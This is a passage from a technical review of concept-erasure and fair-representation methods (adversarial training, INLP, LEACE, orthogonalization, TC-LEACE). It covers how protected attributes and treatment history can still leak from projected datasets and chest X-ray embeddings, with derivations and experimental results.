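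A kernel version of the solution applies the same algebra to nonlinear functions of the features. It requires about $n^3$ steps instead of $p^3$, and on Adult and German Credit it did no better than the linear version. *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) combines the two approaches. The encoder is still a neural network trained by gradient steps, but kernel regressions with exact solutions replace the task head and the adversary. Each encoder update therefore uses the best possible adversary of that kind rather than one that has not yet adapted to the current encoder.

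### Choosing between the two

A projection that equalises the group means has a proven guarantee, but only for linear predictors on the sample used to fit it. Adversarial training is meant to work against all predictors, but it has no guarantee for any of them. Its outcome also depends on the random starting weights, $\lambda$ and when training stops, whereas a closed-form projection gives the same result every time.

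The projection also takes far less computation. It needs only averages or a covariance matrix, and removing a new attribute means computing a new matrix. Using an adversary requires retraining the encoder, which is impossible for someone who gets embeddings from a vendor without access to the model.

Adversarial training is more flexible than projection, however. A neural encoder can learn different features that serve the task without revealing the group, while a projection can only remove information from an existing representation. For example, when R-LACE was applied to photographs of faces to hide from linear classifiers whether a person wears glasses, it put a shadow resembling sunglasses on every face, because no linear map could restore the eyes behind real sunglasses. The flexibility of adversarial training is most useful when the encoder has to be trained anyway and the group differs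 from others in nonlinear ways.

Both approaches need group labels for training. Once trained, Elazar and Goldberg's encoder needs only the text, as direction removal does. Madras and colleagues' encoder still needs the group label as an input, so a lender using it would face the same legal problem as with residualization.

### When the attribute and the task are correlated

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that INLP and adversarial training share a flaw. Both use a classifier to find the attribute, and a classifier uses any features that help predict it. They prove that a classifier can use other features even when one feature identifies the attribute perfectly. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest data point. Logistic regression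 approaches such a classifier on separable data if it trains for long enough.

The table below illustrates the argument. The gender feature alone separates women from men, and the profession feature averages zero in both groups.

| Person | Gender feature | Profession feature | Profession feature after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Woman 2 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Man 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
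| Man 2 | −3 | 1 | 2 |

A classifier that uses only the gender feature has a margin of 1, set by Woman 1 and Man 1, who are closest to its boundary. For these two, the profession feature agrees with gender, so giving both features equal weight moves them further from the boundary and raises the margin to 1.41. The classifier with the largest margin therefore uses profession too. INLP then deletes the direction (1, 1), after which the profession feature averages −1 for women and 1 for men. A fixed model that predicts profession from this feature alone ignored gender before the deletion but now favours men.

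Their argument about adversarial training is similar. Suppose the encoder outputs one number, which should depend only on profession. If gender correctly predicts profession for the people closest to the decision boundary, making the output depend partly on gender moves them away from the boundary and so increases the task's margin. The adversary's accuracy can stay the same, so training pushes the encoder to use gender. The proof assumes a frozen representation followed by one linear layer.

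Kumar and colleagues tested this without those assumptions on three real datasets and a synthetic one, varying how often the task label and the attribute agreed. For INLP, they started with classifiers that did not use the attribute, so a good method should have left them unchanged. On MultiNLI, where the task is to detect contradictions between sentences and the attribute is the presence of words like "never", INLP eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance whenever the correlation was above zero. On two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping early didn't help. On the synthetic data, where the attribute was sentence length and agreed with the task label 80% of the time, the original classifier ignored length, but when accuracy began to drop, changing the length moved the predictions by about 25 percentage points.

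For adversarial training they looked at the minority examples, in which the usual link between task label and attribute is broken. A model that relies on the attribute does badly there. Their score is

$$\psi=\left|1-\frac{\text{accuracy on minority examples}}{\text{accuracy of a model that ignores the attribute}}\right| .$$

Adversarial training lowered $\psi$ on MultiNLI but left it well above zero. On the Twitter datasets it made no significant difference. On the synthetic data, ordinary training gave a score of zero, and adding an adversary raised it.

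Part of this failure comes from how Kumar and colleagues define success: removing only the features that the attribute causes, and keeping task features that merely correlate with it. But if a representation reveals the task label perfectly, and the label agrees with the attribute for 80% of people, a classifier can predict the attribute from the representation with 80% accuracy. Methods that try to make the representation independent of the attribute therefore have to damage it. The cases in which removal made a model depend on an attribute it had previously ignored are harder to excuse.

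They expect every method based on a probing classifier to fail in the same way. Mean projection doesn't train a classifier, and in the table above it deletes exactly the gender feature, because the group means differ only there. But when gender and profession overlap, the difference between the means also includes profession, and deleting that difference mixes the two features, as INLP does here.

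### An orthogonality loss in place of the adversary

A penalty can also take the adversary's place during training. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *On Fairness of Medical Image Classification with Multiple Sensitive Attributes via Learning Orthogonal Representations*, did this for chest X-rays. They first trained one encoder to predict race, sex and age, and applied an SVD to its 128-number embeddings. Three directions captured over 95% of the variation. They then trained a second encoder to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, with two added losses. One penalises the part of each diagnostic embedding that lies in the three sensitive directions:

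$$L_{\text{col}}=\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\|U_k^Tt_i\|^2}{\|t_i\|^2},$$

where $t_i$ is the embedding of image $i$ and $U_k$ holds the directions. The other penalises products, summed across patients, between every diagnostic feature and every sensitive feature.

The penalty across patients resembles OG's constraint $Z^TS=0$, but it uses a learned embedding instead of the labels and penalizes violations instead of requiring the condition to hold exactly. $L_{\text{col}}$ resembles direction removal, but its justification is weaker. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the two encoders have separate coordinate systems, so a direction that encodes race in one may not encode anything in the other. The diagnostic encoder could still keep information about race in its other 125 dimensions.

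The CheXpert dataset was sampled so that rates of pleural effusion differed by about 12 percentage points between groups. The table shows the AUC and the largest difference in true positive or true negative rate between any two combinations of race, sex and age.

| | AUC | Largest difference in rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.863 | 0.224 |
| Trained against an adversary | 0.854 | 0.130 |
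| Orthogonality losses | 0.858 | 0.107 |

Dropping $L_{\text{col}}$ worsened the difference in rates by 2.4 points and dropping the other loss worsened it by 1.8, so both helped in practice. The advantage over the adversary is modest, and the results come from data with an artificially enlarged bias. Deng and colleagues judged fairness by the predictions and did not report training a new classifier to recover race from the diagnostic embeddings.

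### Adding a statistical guarantee

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents FRG, a method that tests its encoder against a new adversary before returning it. The user chooses a limit $\varepsilon$ on the demographic parity gap and a tolerated risk $\delta$ of exceeding it. FRG trains an encoder on one part of the data, freezes it, and trains a new adversary on its output. It then measures the adversary's parity gap on data held out from training both. If the upper end of a confidence interval for the gap is at most $\varepsilon$, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It doesn't test a second encoder on the same held-out data, because with enough attempts one would pass by luck.

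An adversary is the right test because of a simple identity. For a yes-or-no prediction and two groups coded 0 and 1,

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Z=1)-\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid Z=0)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\hat Y,Z)}{\operatorname{Var}(Z)} .$$

The model with the largest parity gap is therefore the one whose predictions covary most with $Z$, whatever its task. If the best adversary's gap stays under $\varepsilon$, so does the gap of every other model trained on the representation. OG controls the covariance of the features with $Z$, while the parity gap depends on the covariance of the final decision with $Z$, after any nonlinear steps and thresholds.

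Luo and colleagues trained each method on 20 random training sets from Adult and two other datasets, with $\delta=0.1$. FRG returned an encoder in at least 90% of runs and kept the gap below $\varepsilon$ in at least 90%. Several earlier methods, including that of Madras and colleagues, met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. FARE, an earlier method with certificates, also kept to the limits, but its certified bounds were often several times larger than the gap the user wanted.

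The guarantee assumes that the adversary is the best possible one. In practice it is a network trained by gradient descent, and if a stronger model exists, the true gap may exceed $\varepsilon$. Earlier adversaries were trained against an encoder that was still changing, which made their results misleading. Freezing the encoder first avoids this problem but doesn't rule out a stronger adversary. FRG's encoder also takes the group label as an input, so encoding a new person requires their label.

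## Recovering the removed labels from a projected dataset

Aliverti and colleagues present OG as a way to release one adjusted dataset for general use. A court system might, for instance, publish adjusted criminal records without the race column, but this would protect the defendants' race only if nobody could work it out from the adjusted features. Johansson (2024) found in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* that projecting a whole dataset can encode the removed labels in the arrangement of its rows. People end up slightly closer to members of the other group than to their own, which is sometimes enough to reconstruct both groups.

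Neighbours in the projected dataset have opposite labels, even if the original features were unrelated to the labels. Gonen and Goldberg found a different effect in word embeddings, where words with the same gender bias stayed close together after debiasing.

### Why a left-out person looks like the other group

Suppose that a projection has given both groups the same mean $c$. Take a person with features $x$ out of a group of $m$ people. The mean of the remaining members is

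$$c'=\frac{mc-x}{m-1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad x-c'=\frac{m}{m-1}\,(x-c).$$

The other group's mean is still $c$, so the left-out person is $m/(m-1)$ times as far from their own group's mean as from the other group's. A nearest-mean classifier, which assigns each person to the group with the closer mean, therefore misclassifies this person unless they are exactly at $c$, where both distances are zero.

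If the features were unrelated to the labels and the groups were equal in size, the classifier should be right about half the time. With mean projection, Johansson always got a leave-one-out accuracy of exactly 0%. This reveals the held-out label as fully as an accuracy of 100% would, because anyone who knows all the other labels can compute the prediction and reverse it.

In the original four-person table, residualization leaves only features 2 and 3, and both groups have their mean at the origin.

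| Person left out | Features 2 and 3 | Mean of own group without them | Distance to it | Distance to other group's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0.5) | (−1, −0.5) | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| B | (−1, −0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| C | (1, −0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| D | (−1, 0.5) | (1, −0.5) | 2.24 | 1.12 |

The classifier mislabels all four people. With two people per group ($m=2$), the distances differ by a factor of two. With 1,000 people per group, the factor is only 1.001, but the classifier still mislabels everyone.

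Johansson states the theorem only for mean projection, but the proof uses only the equal sample means, so the theorem should also hold for residualization, OG, fair PCA and LEACE on the data used to fit them. He did not test this inference. Because linear guardedness requires equal means, the effect should occur in any dataset that is perfectly guarded on its own rows.

A similar argument applies when a researcher leaves out a larger part of the data. With centred labels and features, the sum of $z_ix_i$ over the whole projected dataset is zero, so for any split

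$$\sum_{\text{training}}z_ix_i=-\sum_{\text{test}}z_ix_i .$$

If the first group has higher values of some feature in the training part, it must tend to have lower values in the test part. A linear classifier therefore learns a pattern that tends to be reversed in the test part.

### Johansson's experiments

Johansson's experiments used INLP, which removes classifier directions one at a time and does not make the class means exactly equal after each round. The features were either random numbers unrelated to the labels or representations of reviews, using 1,024 weighted word counts or 768 numbers from BERT. The label to remove was positive or negative sentiment for the reviews and an arbitrary label for the random data. In each case, the label's two values were equally common.

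He then trained logistic regressions to predict the removed sentiment from the projected reviews, using 32-fold cross-validation (training on 31 parts of the data and testing on the remaining one, in turn). Accuracy fell far below 50% within a few rounds of INLP. It dropped to zero almost immediately for word counts but took more rounds to fall for BERT features, especially in larger datasets.

A score below chance doesn't by itself prove that a projection has rearranged the data. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, got an average AUC of 0.23 from logistic regressions on random data. Leaving out a member of one class makes that class slightly rarer in the training data, so the model is biased towards the other class. They corrected this bias by also dropping a random member of the opposite class. That correction would not help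 in the four-person table, where the classifier still gets A wrong after C or D is dropped.

Two other results also suggest that the projection is responsible. Johansson compared the predicted probabilities with those of a model trained on random labels, and the two distributions clearly differed. He also found, without using cross-validation, that a review's nearest neighbour tended to have the opposite label.

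The last experiment tested whether the groups could be recovered without using any labels. It used anti-clustering, which looks for groups whose members are as different from each other as possible. On the projected data, this method often reproduced the original labels perfectly, particularly when there were many more features than rows. It could do so even for random data, where the labels had been impossible to guess before the projection.

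Anti-clustering works on the four-person table because the true groups, AB and CD, have the largest total distance within pairs. Their total is 4.47, compared with 4 for AD and BC and 2 for AC and BD. More generally, if two groups of $m$ people have the same mean and the same average squared distance from it, the average squared distance between members of the same group is $m/(m-1)$ times that between members of different groups. In large groups this difference is too small to see in any one pair, but anti-clustering can add it up over many pairs.

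Anti-clustering recovers the groups but doesn't show which label belongs to each. Someone who knows the label of one or two people in the dataset could usually work that out.

### A misleading measure of removal

Johansson also computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of how far apart two groups' distributions are. On the BERT features, the MMD fell steadily with each round of INLP, as hoped, even though the dataset was becoming more informative about the labels.

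The MMD summarises whole groups, so it can miss where each person lies relative to everyone else. It can also be lower than chance would produce, because mean projection makes the group means identical, whereas two random samples from the same population have slightly different means. Someone searching for the hidden groups can therefore look for a way of splitting the dataset that gives identical means.

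### More features than people

Johansson says that he does not clearly understand the role of the number of features, but counting equations explains part of it. Let $v$ be the unknown list of centred labels, one for each of the $n$ people. Equal means require $v$ to be orthogonal to every column of the projected data, which gives one equation per feature. The entries of $v$ must also add up to zero. In the four-person table, the equations are

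$$v_A-v_B+v_C-v_D=0,\qquad v_A-v_B-v_C+v_D=0,\qquad v_A+v_B+v_C+v_D=0 .$$

The first two give $v_A=v_B$ and $v_C=v_D$, and the third gives $v_A=-v_C$. Apart from a scale factor, the only solution is the true grouping.

The same happens in larger datasets with at least as many features as people, unless some features or people are redundant. After residualization or mean projection on a two-group label, a computer can find the groups by solving a linear system, without anti-clustering. With fewer features, the system has many solutions, only one of which is the true labels.

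For OG, how easily the labels can be recovered depends on the rank $k$ rather than the number of features. The brain-scan data had 2,278 features for 1,065 people, so plain residualization would have revealed exactly which people shared a scanner. OG first reduced the data to rank 100 or less, which leaves at most 100 independent equations for 1,065 unknowns. This truncation gives some protection but doesn't guarantee that the labels stay hidden, because each label can take only two values, which rules out most of the remaining solutions. Finding the right one could still take a very long search.

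### Below-chance results in brain imaging

Neuroimaging researchers had encountered the problem earlier with residualization. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) predicted gender from the MRI scans of 217 people and wanted to exclude the effect of brain size, which is larger on average in men. When they regressed brain size out of all the scans together before cross-validating, many of their models did significantly worse than chance.

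They reproduced this by residualizing random features on a variable correlated with the label they were predicting. Accuracy fell as the correlation and the number of features rose, reaching 0% with 1,000 features and a variable identical to the label. After truncation, OG residualizes on the label itself, so this result supports extending Johansson's theorem to residualization.

Fitting the regression on the training part of each fold and applying it unchanged to the test part brought accuracy on random data back to 50%. On the real scans, the models predicted gender better than chance, but less accurately than without the correction.

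The mistake can produce false scientific conclusions. In a 2013 study, Todd and colleagues seemed able to tell from brain activity which rule a person was following, but the signal vanished once they regressed out reaction times. Snoek and colleagues suspect that this correction may have hidden the signal, since a later study that handled reaction times differently found it in many parts of the brain.

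Projection can also distort estimates of cause and effect. Suppose economists want to know how International Monetary Fund loan programmes affect child mortality, and use documents about each country to account for its circumstances. The documents may also mention the programme, so the economists might try to project that information out. A common method then uses the text to predict each country's probability of having a programme, and gives each country that has one a weight of one divided by that probability. If the projection lowers the predicted probability for one of these countries from 0.5 to 0.1, its weight rises from 2 to 10.

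Johansson warned that projection could be risky for such studies. *Detecting and Mitigating Treatment Leakage in Text-Based Causal Inference* (Daoud, Johansson and Jerzak, 2026) nevertheless includes INLP among four ways to clean the text. Across these methods, moderate removal worked best, and very strict removal made the estimates less precise.

### When the arrangement does no harm

The effect matters little if the projected data are used only to train a model. The arrangement of the training rows does not extend to new people, so the model cannot use it to identify their group. The lender or hospital in the earlier examples can still fit a projection on past cases and apply it to new ones.

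Whole-dataset projection can also be useful when the labels are not secret. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) fitted LEACE on the same documents they then searched and clustered, to stop language or source from dominating the comparison. In one test, they used each German or Italian summary of a Swiss court case to search about 3,800 documents for its counterpart in the other language. With one embedding model, the share of searches that ranked the right document first rose from 0.18 to 0.83.

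The improvement probably arises because language had dominated the distances before the projection. Part of such a gain could in principle be an artefact, since the projection moves documents closer to those in the other language and the correct answer is always one of them. But with about 1,900 documents per language, the factor $m/(m-1)$ is only about 1.0005, far too small to explain this improvement. Fan and colleagues also applied their fitted projections to unrelated datasets and found no loss of quality there.

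No published study seems to have tried anti-clustering on data projected with LEACE or OG, so it is unknown how often the labels can be recovered in practice after either projection.

### Releasing one adjusted dataset

Publishing the file is the riskiest use, because anyone can then analyse the rows for as long as they like. Johansson concludes that nobody should treat these projections as privacy protection, and notes that the inventors of the methods he studied never claimed they were. This undermines the case for publishing one OG-adjusted dataset for every purpose if the group labels are meant to stay secret. If the labels are already public, as a scanner's serial number might be, the arrangement reveals nothing new, though it can still distort cross-validation done by anyone who downloads the file.

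Residualized counts can reveal the groups even without anti-clustering. Suppose the average number of prior offences is 4.3 in one group and 2.8 in the other. Subtracting each group's average turns 5 priors into 0.7 for someone in the first group and 2.2 for someone in the second. Because the original counts are whole numbers, the decimal part of each adjusted value identifies the group. OG's truncation usually blurs this pattern because the compressed values are no longer whole numbers, but a rank high enough to reproduce the data exactly would leave it intact.

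The safer procedure is to set some people aside, fit a direction-removal method such as mean projection or LEACE on them, and release only the projected rows of the others. The projection then doesn't depend on the released people's labels, and the means of the released groups differ slightly, as they would in random samples. However, the released file is smaller, and the guarantee is weaker because a linear probe may still detect small differences between the groups. Residualization is poorly suited to this procedure because it uses the label of every person it adjusts, so the decimals reveal as much as before.

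A nonlinear model may still recover the group after this procedure, and so may a model that compares people with the same task label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) studies the second problem, called conditional leakage, in shared embeddings.

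## Protected information in shared chest X-ray embeddings

Hospitals that want others to train diagnostic models on their data can share embeddings instead of the X-rays. The embeddings take up less space, and recipients only have to fit a small model to them. Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset*, released a collection of embeddings to researchers with approved access. However, *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings* (2025) reports that embeddings from two models leaked patients' age, sex, ethnicity and type of insurance.

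### Residualizing the embeddings

Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues proposed residualizing chest X-ray embeddings on age, sex and race in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023). This method is OG without the truncated SVD. They tested it on embeddings from three models, including Google's CXR Foundation, using 181,342 training scans from MIMIC and 76,205 from CheXpert. They adjusted the test patients' embeddings in a separate regression that used those patients' own labels.

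Before the adjustment, the attributes influenced the diagnoses. When a logistic regression used CXR Foundation embeddings to detect pleural effusion, ten more years of age raised the predicted odds by about 50%, and being Black rather than white halved them. After the adjustment, all these effects were exactly zero, as residualization guarantees.

The AUC for predicting sex from the same embeddings fell from 0.979 to 0.507. This is also weak evidence because, as in the simulations of Aliverti and colleagues, the adjustment used the test set's own labels. The average AUC across 14 diagnostic labels fell by 1.4% for CXR Foundation, barely changed for the other two models on MIMIC, and rose by up to 1.8% on CheXpert. However, the share of pleural effusions detected fell from 61% to 49% with CXR Foundation embeddings and from 51% to 32% with one of the other models. Since the AUC changed little,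 a hospital could probably recover most of the lost detections by choosing a new cut-off.

Weber and colleagues warn that the adjustment is unreliable with few test patients. For patients whose attributes are unknown, they suggest correcting the diagnostic model's weights instead. They acknowledge that their analysis is linear. A linear test cannot establish all that the title of the published version, *Preventing Sensitive Information Leakage via Post-Hoc Orthogonalization* (2025), implies.

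A nonlinear test gave very different results. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, residualized MIMIC embeddings and trained a small neural network on them. The network predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91, while linear probes on the original embeddings had averaged 0.94 and 0.83.

Kim and colleagues mainly studied when removing an attribute harms diagnosis. They removed 24 attributes, one at a time, from the embeddings of six models and retrained linear classifiers for ten findings. Removing sex lowered the average AUC by less than 0.001 and removing race lowered it by 0.0015, even though both were easy to predict. Removing heart failure, which was harder to predict, lowered it by 0.018. The association between attribute and finding, measured by the logarithm of their odds ratio,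 was the best predictor of the drop in AUC and explained about half of its variation. Removing race barely changed the gap in AUC between racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070.

### What the diagnosis reveals by itself

A strong association between attribute and diagnosis also makes it harder to say what counts as a leak. Suppose a hospital shares embeddings so that others can detect pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air around the lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube that drains the air. Anyone who can detect pneumothorax from the embeddings can therefore guess which patients are more likely to have a tube, and the hospital can't prevent this without making the embeddings useless for detecting pneumothorax.

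In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, Haijun He and colleagues call this kind of guess imputation. They distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is what the embedding reveals about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Let $Y=1$ mean pneumothorax and $Z=1$ a chest tube, and let

$$\beta=\Pr(Y=1\mid Z=1)-\Pr(Y=1\mid Z=0).$$

Someone who knows only the diagnosis can predict the tube with an AUC of at most $\tfrac12+\tfrac12|\beta|$. In the data that He and colleagues used, 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without one show a pneumothorax, so the maximum AUC is 0.886.

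An attacker (anyone who tries to infer $Z$) with an AUC above the ceiling must be using conditional leakage, but one with a lower AUC may be using it too. Such an attacker may be poor at detecting the diagnosis but good at telling which patients with the same diagnosis have a tube. The conditional AUC measures how well the attacker does this by comparing only patients with the same diagnosis. It is 0.5 if the embedding reveals nothing about the tube beyond what the diagnosis does.

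The diagnosis explains much less of what an X-ray embedding reveals about race. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022) found that models predicted race far better from chest X-rays than from the diagnostic labels alone, so most of this information is probably conditional leakage.

### Why equal group means cause leakage within a diagnosis

LEACE, residualization and the other linear methods give every group the same mean embedding. He et al. proved that an embedding cannot both have equal group means and prevent conditional leakage whenever $Y$ and $Z$ are associated and the embedding remains linearly useful for $Y$.

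Let $q=\Pr(Y=1)$. For patients with diagnosis $y$, let $\rho_y$ be the share with a tube, $m_y$ the average embedding, and $c_y$ the covariance of the embedding with $Z$. The average of $xZ$ among these patients is $c_y+\rho_ym_y$. Averaging this over both diagnoses and subtracting the product of the overall means gives the law of total covariance:

$$\Sigma_{XZ}=(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1+q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(m_1-m_0).$$

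The terms with $c_0$ and $c_1$ come from differences within each diagnosis, and the last term comes from imputation. Equal group means require $\Sigma_{XZ}=0$, so

$$(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1=-q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(m_1-m_0).$$

If tubes are more common with pneumothorax, $\rho_1-\rho_0$ is nonzero. If a linear model can still detect pneumothorax from the embedding, $m_1-m_0$ is also nonzero. The right side is then nonzero, so $c_0$ or $c_1$ must be nonzero, and a linear probe can detect the tube within at least one diagnosis.

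The table below shows the conflict for eight patients and one feature, which starts as an exact copy of the diagnosis.

| Number of patients | Pneumothorax | Tube | Feature | Feature after residualization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | yes | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | yes | no | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | no | yes | 0 | −0.75 |
| 3 | no | no | 0 | −0.25 |

The original feature has no conditional leakage because all patients with the same diagnosis have the same value. It averages 0.75 among patients with a tube and 0.25 among those without one, and residualization subtracts these averages. Both groups then average zero, but the feature now identifies every patient's tube status. LEACE must apply the same transformation to every patient, so with only one feature it has to replace every value with the same constant, which prevents the leak but also removes the information about diagnosis.

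Choosing a different linear method doesn't avoid the problem. SPLINCE, which preserves the covariance with the task label, keeps $m_1-m_0$ intact, so it must leak. He et al. also proved a stronger version for nonlinear methods. If $Y$ and $Z$ are associated, an embedding that is independent of $Z$ but still informative about $Y$ must reveal something about $Z$ within a diagnosis.

LEACE can leak protected information even if $Y$ and $Z$ are unrelated, because it deletes only one direction for a two-group attribute, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ may point in different directions.

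### The cost to diagnosis

Equalizing the group means also makes some patients harder to diagnose. In the table, a patient with both a pneumothorax and a tube originally scored 1 point higher than a patient with neither, but scores only 0.5 higher after residualization. The difference between a patient with an untreated pneumothorax and one with only a tube grows from 1 to 1.5. Of the 16 ways to pair a patient who has a pneumothorax with one who doesn't, nine are of the first kind and only one is of the second.

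In real data the scores overlap, so a smaller difference causes more errors. Suppose that the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in all four combinations of diagnosis and tube, and that the AUC for diagnosis is $A$ both among patients with tubes and among those without. With a positive $\beta$, equal group means reduce the AUC for separating patients with both from patients with neither to

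$$\Phi\big((1-\beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $A=0.90$ and $\beta=0.77$, the result is 0.62. A hospital can compute this from the original embeddings before deciding whether to erase anything.

### Erasing within each diagnosis

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, which removes $c_0$ and $c_1$ instead of $\Sigma_{XZ}$:

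$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P_CW(x-\mu).$$

As in LEACE, $W$ whitens the features and $\mu$ is the overall mean. The matrix $P_C$ projects onto the space spanned by $Wc_0$ and $Wc_1$, so TC-LEACE deletes at most two directions. In the example with eight patients, $c_0$ and $c_1$ are both zero, so TC-LEACE leaves the feature unchanged.

TC-LEACE is equivalent to applying LEACE to two artificial label columns, one for each diagnosis. The column for diagnosis $y$ contains $Z-\rho_y$ for patients with that diagnosis and zero for everyone else. Its covariance with the embedding is $\Pr(Y=y)\,c_y$, so LEACE removes exactly the covariance within that diagnosis. TC-LEACE therefore also makes the smallest average squared change that meets its requirement. Fitting it requires $Y$ and $Z$ for every patient in the sample, but applying it to new patients requires neither.

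What it gives up is linear guardedness over the whole population. Once $c_0$ and $c_1$ are zero, the law of total covariance leaves

$$\Sigma_{XZ}=q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(m_1-m_0),$$

with all quantities now computed after erasure. The average embeddings of patients with and without tubes still differ, but only as much as their diagnoses imply. A linear probe trained on everyone can detect this difference.

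### Testing for chest tubes

To test the two methods, He and colleagues used CANDID-PTX, a set of 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand on which experts had marked pneumothoraces and chest tubes. A pneumothorax appears in 3,196 images, a chest tube in 1,423, and both in 1,253. The main embeddings came from RAD-DINO, whose documented training data do not include this dataset.

The researchers divided the patients into five parts and tested on each in turn. They trained the attacker on erased embeddings from patients whose data had not been used to fit the erasure. This attacker could represent a participating hospital that knows which of its own patients had tubes and wants to learn which other patients did. For each test part, the researchers used a logistic regression or a small neural network as the attacker, whichever did better on validation data. The conditional attacker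 also received the diagnosis.

| AUC | Untouched | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all patients compared | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, conditional | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, conditional, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

After LEACE, the embeddings still contained a good deal of information about who had been treated, as the conditional AUC of 0.771 shows. Two common checks would not have detected this. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the theory guarantees. The attacker without the diagnosis reached 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone.

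The overall AUC for the tube also ranks the two methods wrongly if the aim is to limit conditional leakage. It is higher for TC-LEACE because TC-LEACE is designed to keep the information about the tube that the diagnosis implies. The conditional AUCs are practically equal, and TC-LEACE avoids 76% of LEACE's loss in linear diagnosis.

Most of that loss, 73%, came from comparisons between patients who differed in both diagnosis and tube status. The linear model's AUC for separating treated pneumothoraces from images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube fell from about 0.95 to 0.61 after LEACE. For untreated pneumothoraces, the AUC fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. The neural network lost little because it could still use nonlinear patterns to predict the diagnosis, so LEACE mostly harmed recipients who used simple models.

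Some of the original accuracy may not have been worth keeping, because a model that recognises chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs does not help patients who have yet to be treated. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* found that all the models it tested did worse on images without chest tubes, which suggests that they relied on this shortcut. But TC-LEACE's advantage over LEACE does not come only from preserving the shortcut, since its AUC for pneumothorax on images without tubes was 0.854, compared with 0.808 for LEACE.

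Part of the remaining linear leakage came from applying the erasure to new patients. In a follow-up analysis, He and colleagues fitted each method on the same embeddings they released. After LEACE, a linear attacker had conditional AUCs of 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. After TC-LEACE, these fell to 0.502 and 0.483. The difference is the leakage that LEACE leaves even on its own fitting data. However, hospitals should be careful about fitting on the patients whose embeddings they release, because equal means within each diagnosis could expose those patients to the kind of reconstruction Johansson described.

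Neither method stops a nonlinear attacker. With TC-LEACE fitted on the released embeddings, a neural network still reached a conditional AUC of 0.655. Against such attackers, He and colleagues recommend either nonlinear erasure within each diagnosis, which they did not develop, or safeguards such as restricted access and data use agreements.

The results were similar for two other embedding models, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, but less favourable to TC-LEACE. TC-LEACE still avoided about three quarters of the linear loss, but its conditional AUC was about 0.02 higher than LEACE's. Based on how much the conditional AUC varied by chance, He and colleagues had set a margin of 0.0785 for such increases. This margin is generous, so staying within it is weak evidence of equal protection, although for RAD-DINO the two methods differed by much less than the margin.

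The chest-tube test also includes only 170 images that show a tube without a pneumothorax. About 100 of them were available each time to estimate one of the 768-dimensional directions that TC-LEACE deletes. Among patients without pneumothorax, the linear attacker was stronger after TC-LEACE (0.651) than after LEACE (0.608). The researchers had also explored this dataset before fixing their hypotheses, so the test does not independently confirm them.

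### When residualization increases the leak

He and colleagues also tried the residualization that Weber and colleagues had proposed. It increased the conditional AUC of a neural network for all three embedding models:

| Embedding model | Untouched | Residualized |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO | 0.877 | 0.944 |
| DINOv2 | 0.814 | 0.880 |
| BiomedCLIP | 0.803 | 0.946 |

The increases range from 0.066 to 0.142. The example with eight patients shows how this can happen. Residualization shifts each patient's embedding by an amount that depends on tube status, and the shift includes the difference due to diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this adds a new difference between those who had a tube and those who did not. An attacker who knows the diagnosis, or can infer it from the embedding, can use that difference to work out who had a tube.

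A hospital that residualized these embeddings to protect its patients would therefore make their treatment history easier to infer. The effect may be much smaller for sex or race, which are often less strongly associated with the diagnosis, but the results of Kim and colleagues show that a neural network can still predict them after residualization.

### Faces and birds

He and colleagues needed more than one pair of attributes to see how the leak depends on the strength of the association, so they repeated the test on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photos with labels such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". They chose 100 pairs of labels in advance, treating one label in each pair as the task and the other as sensitive. The 85 pairs with enough photos of every combination had values of $|\beta|$ from 0 to 0.684. For the main test, they used only people they had set aside before forming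 their hypotheses.

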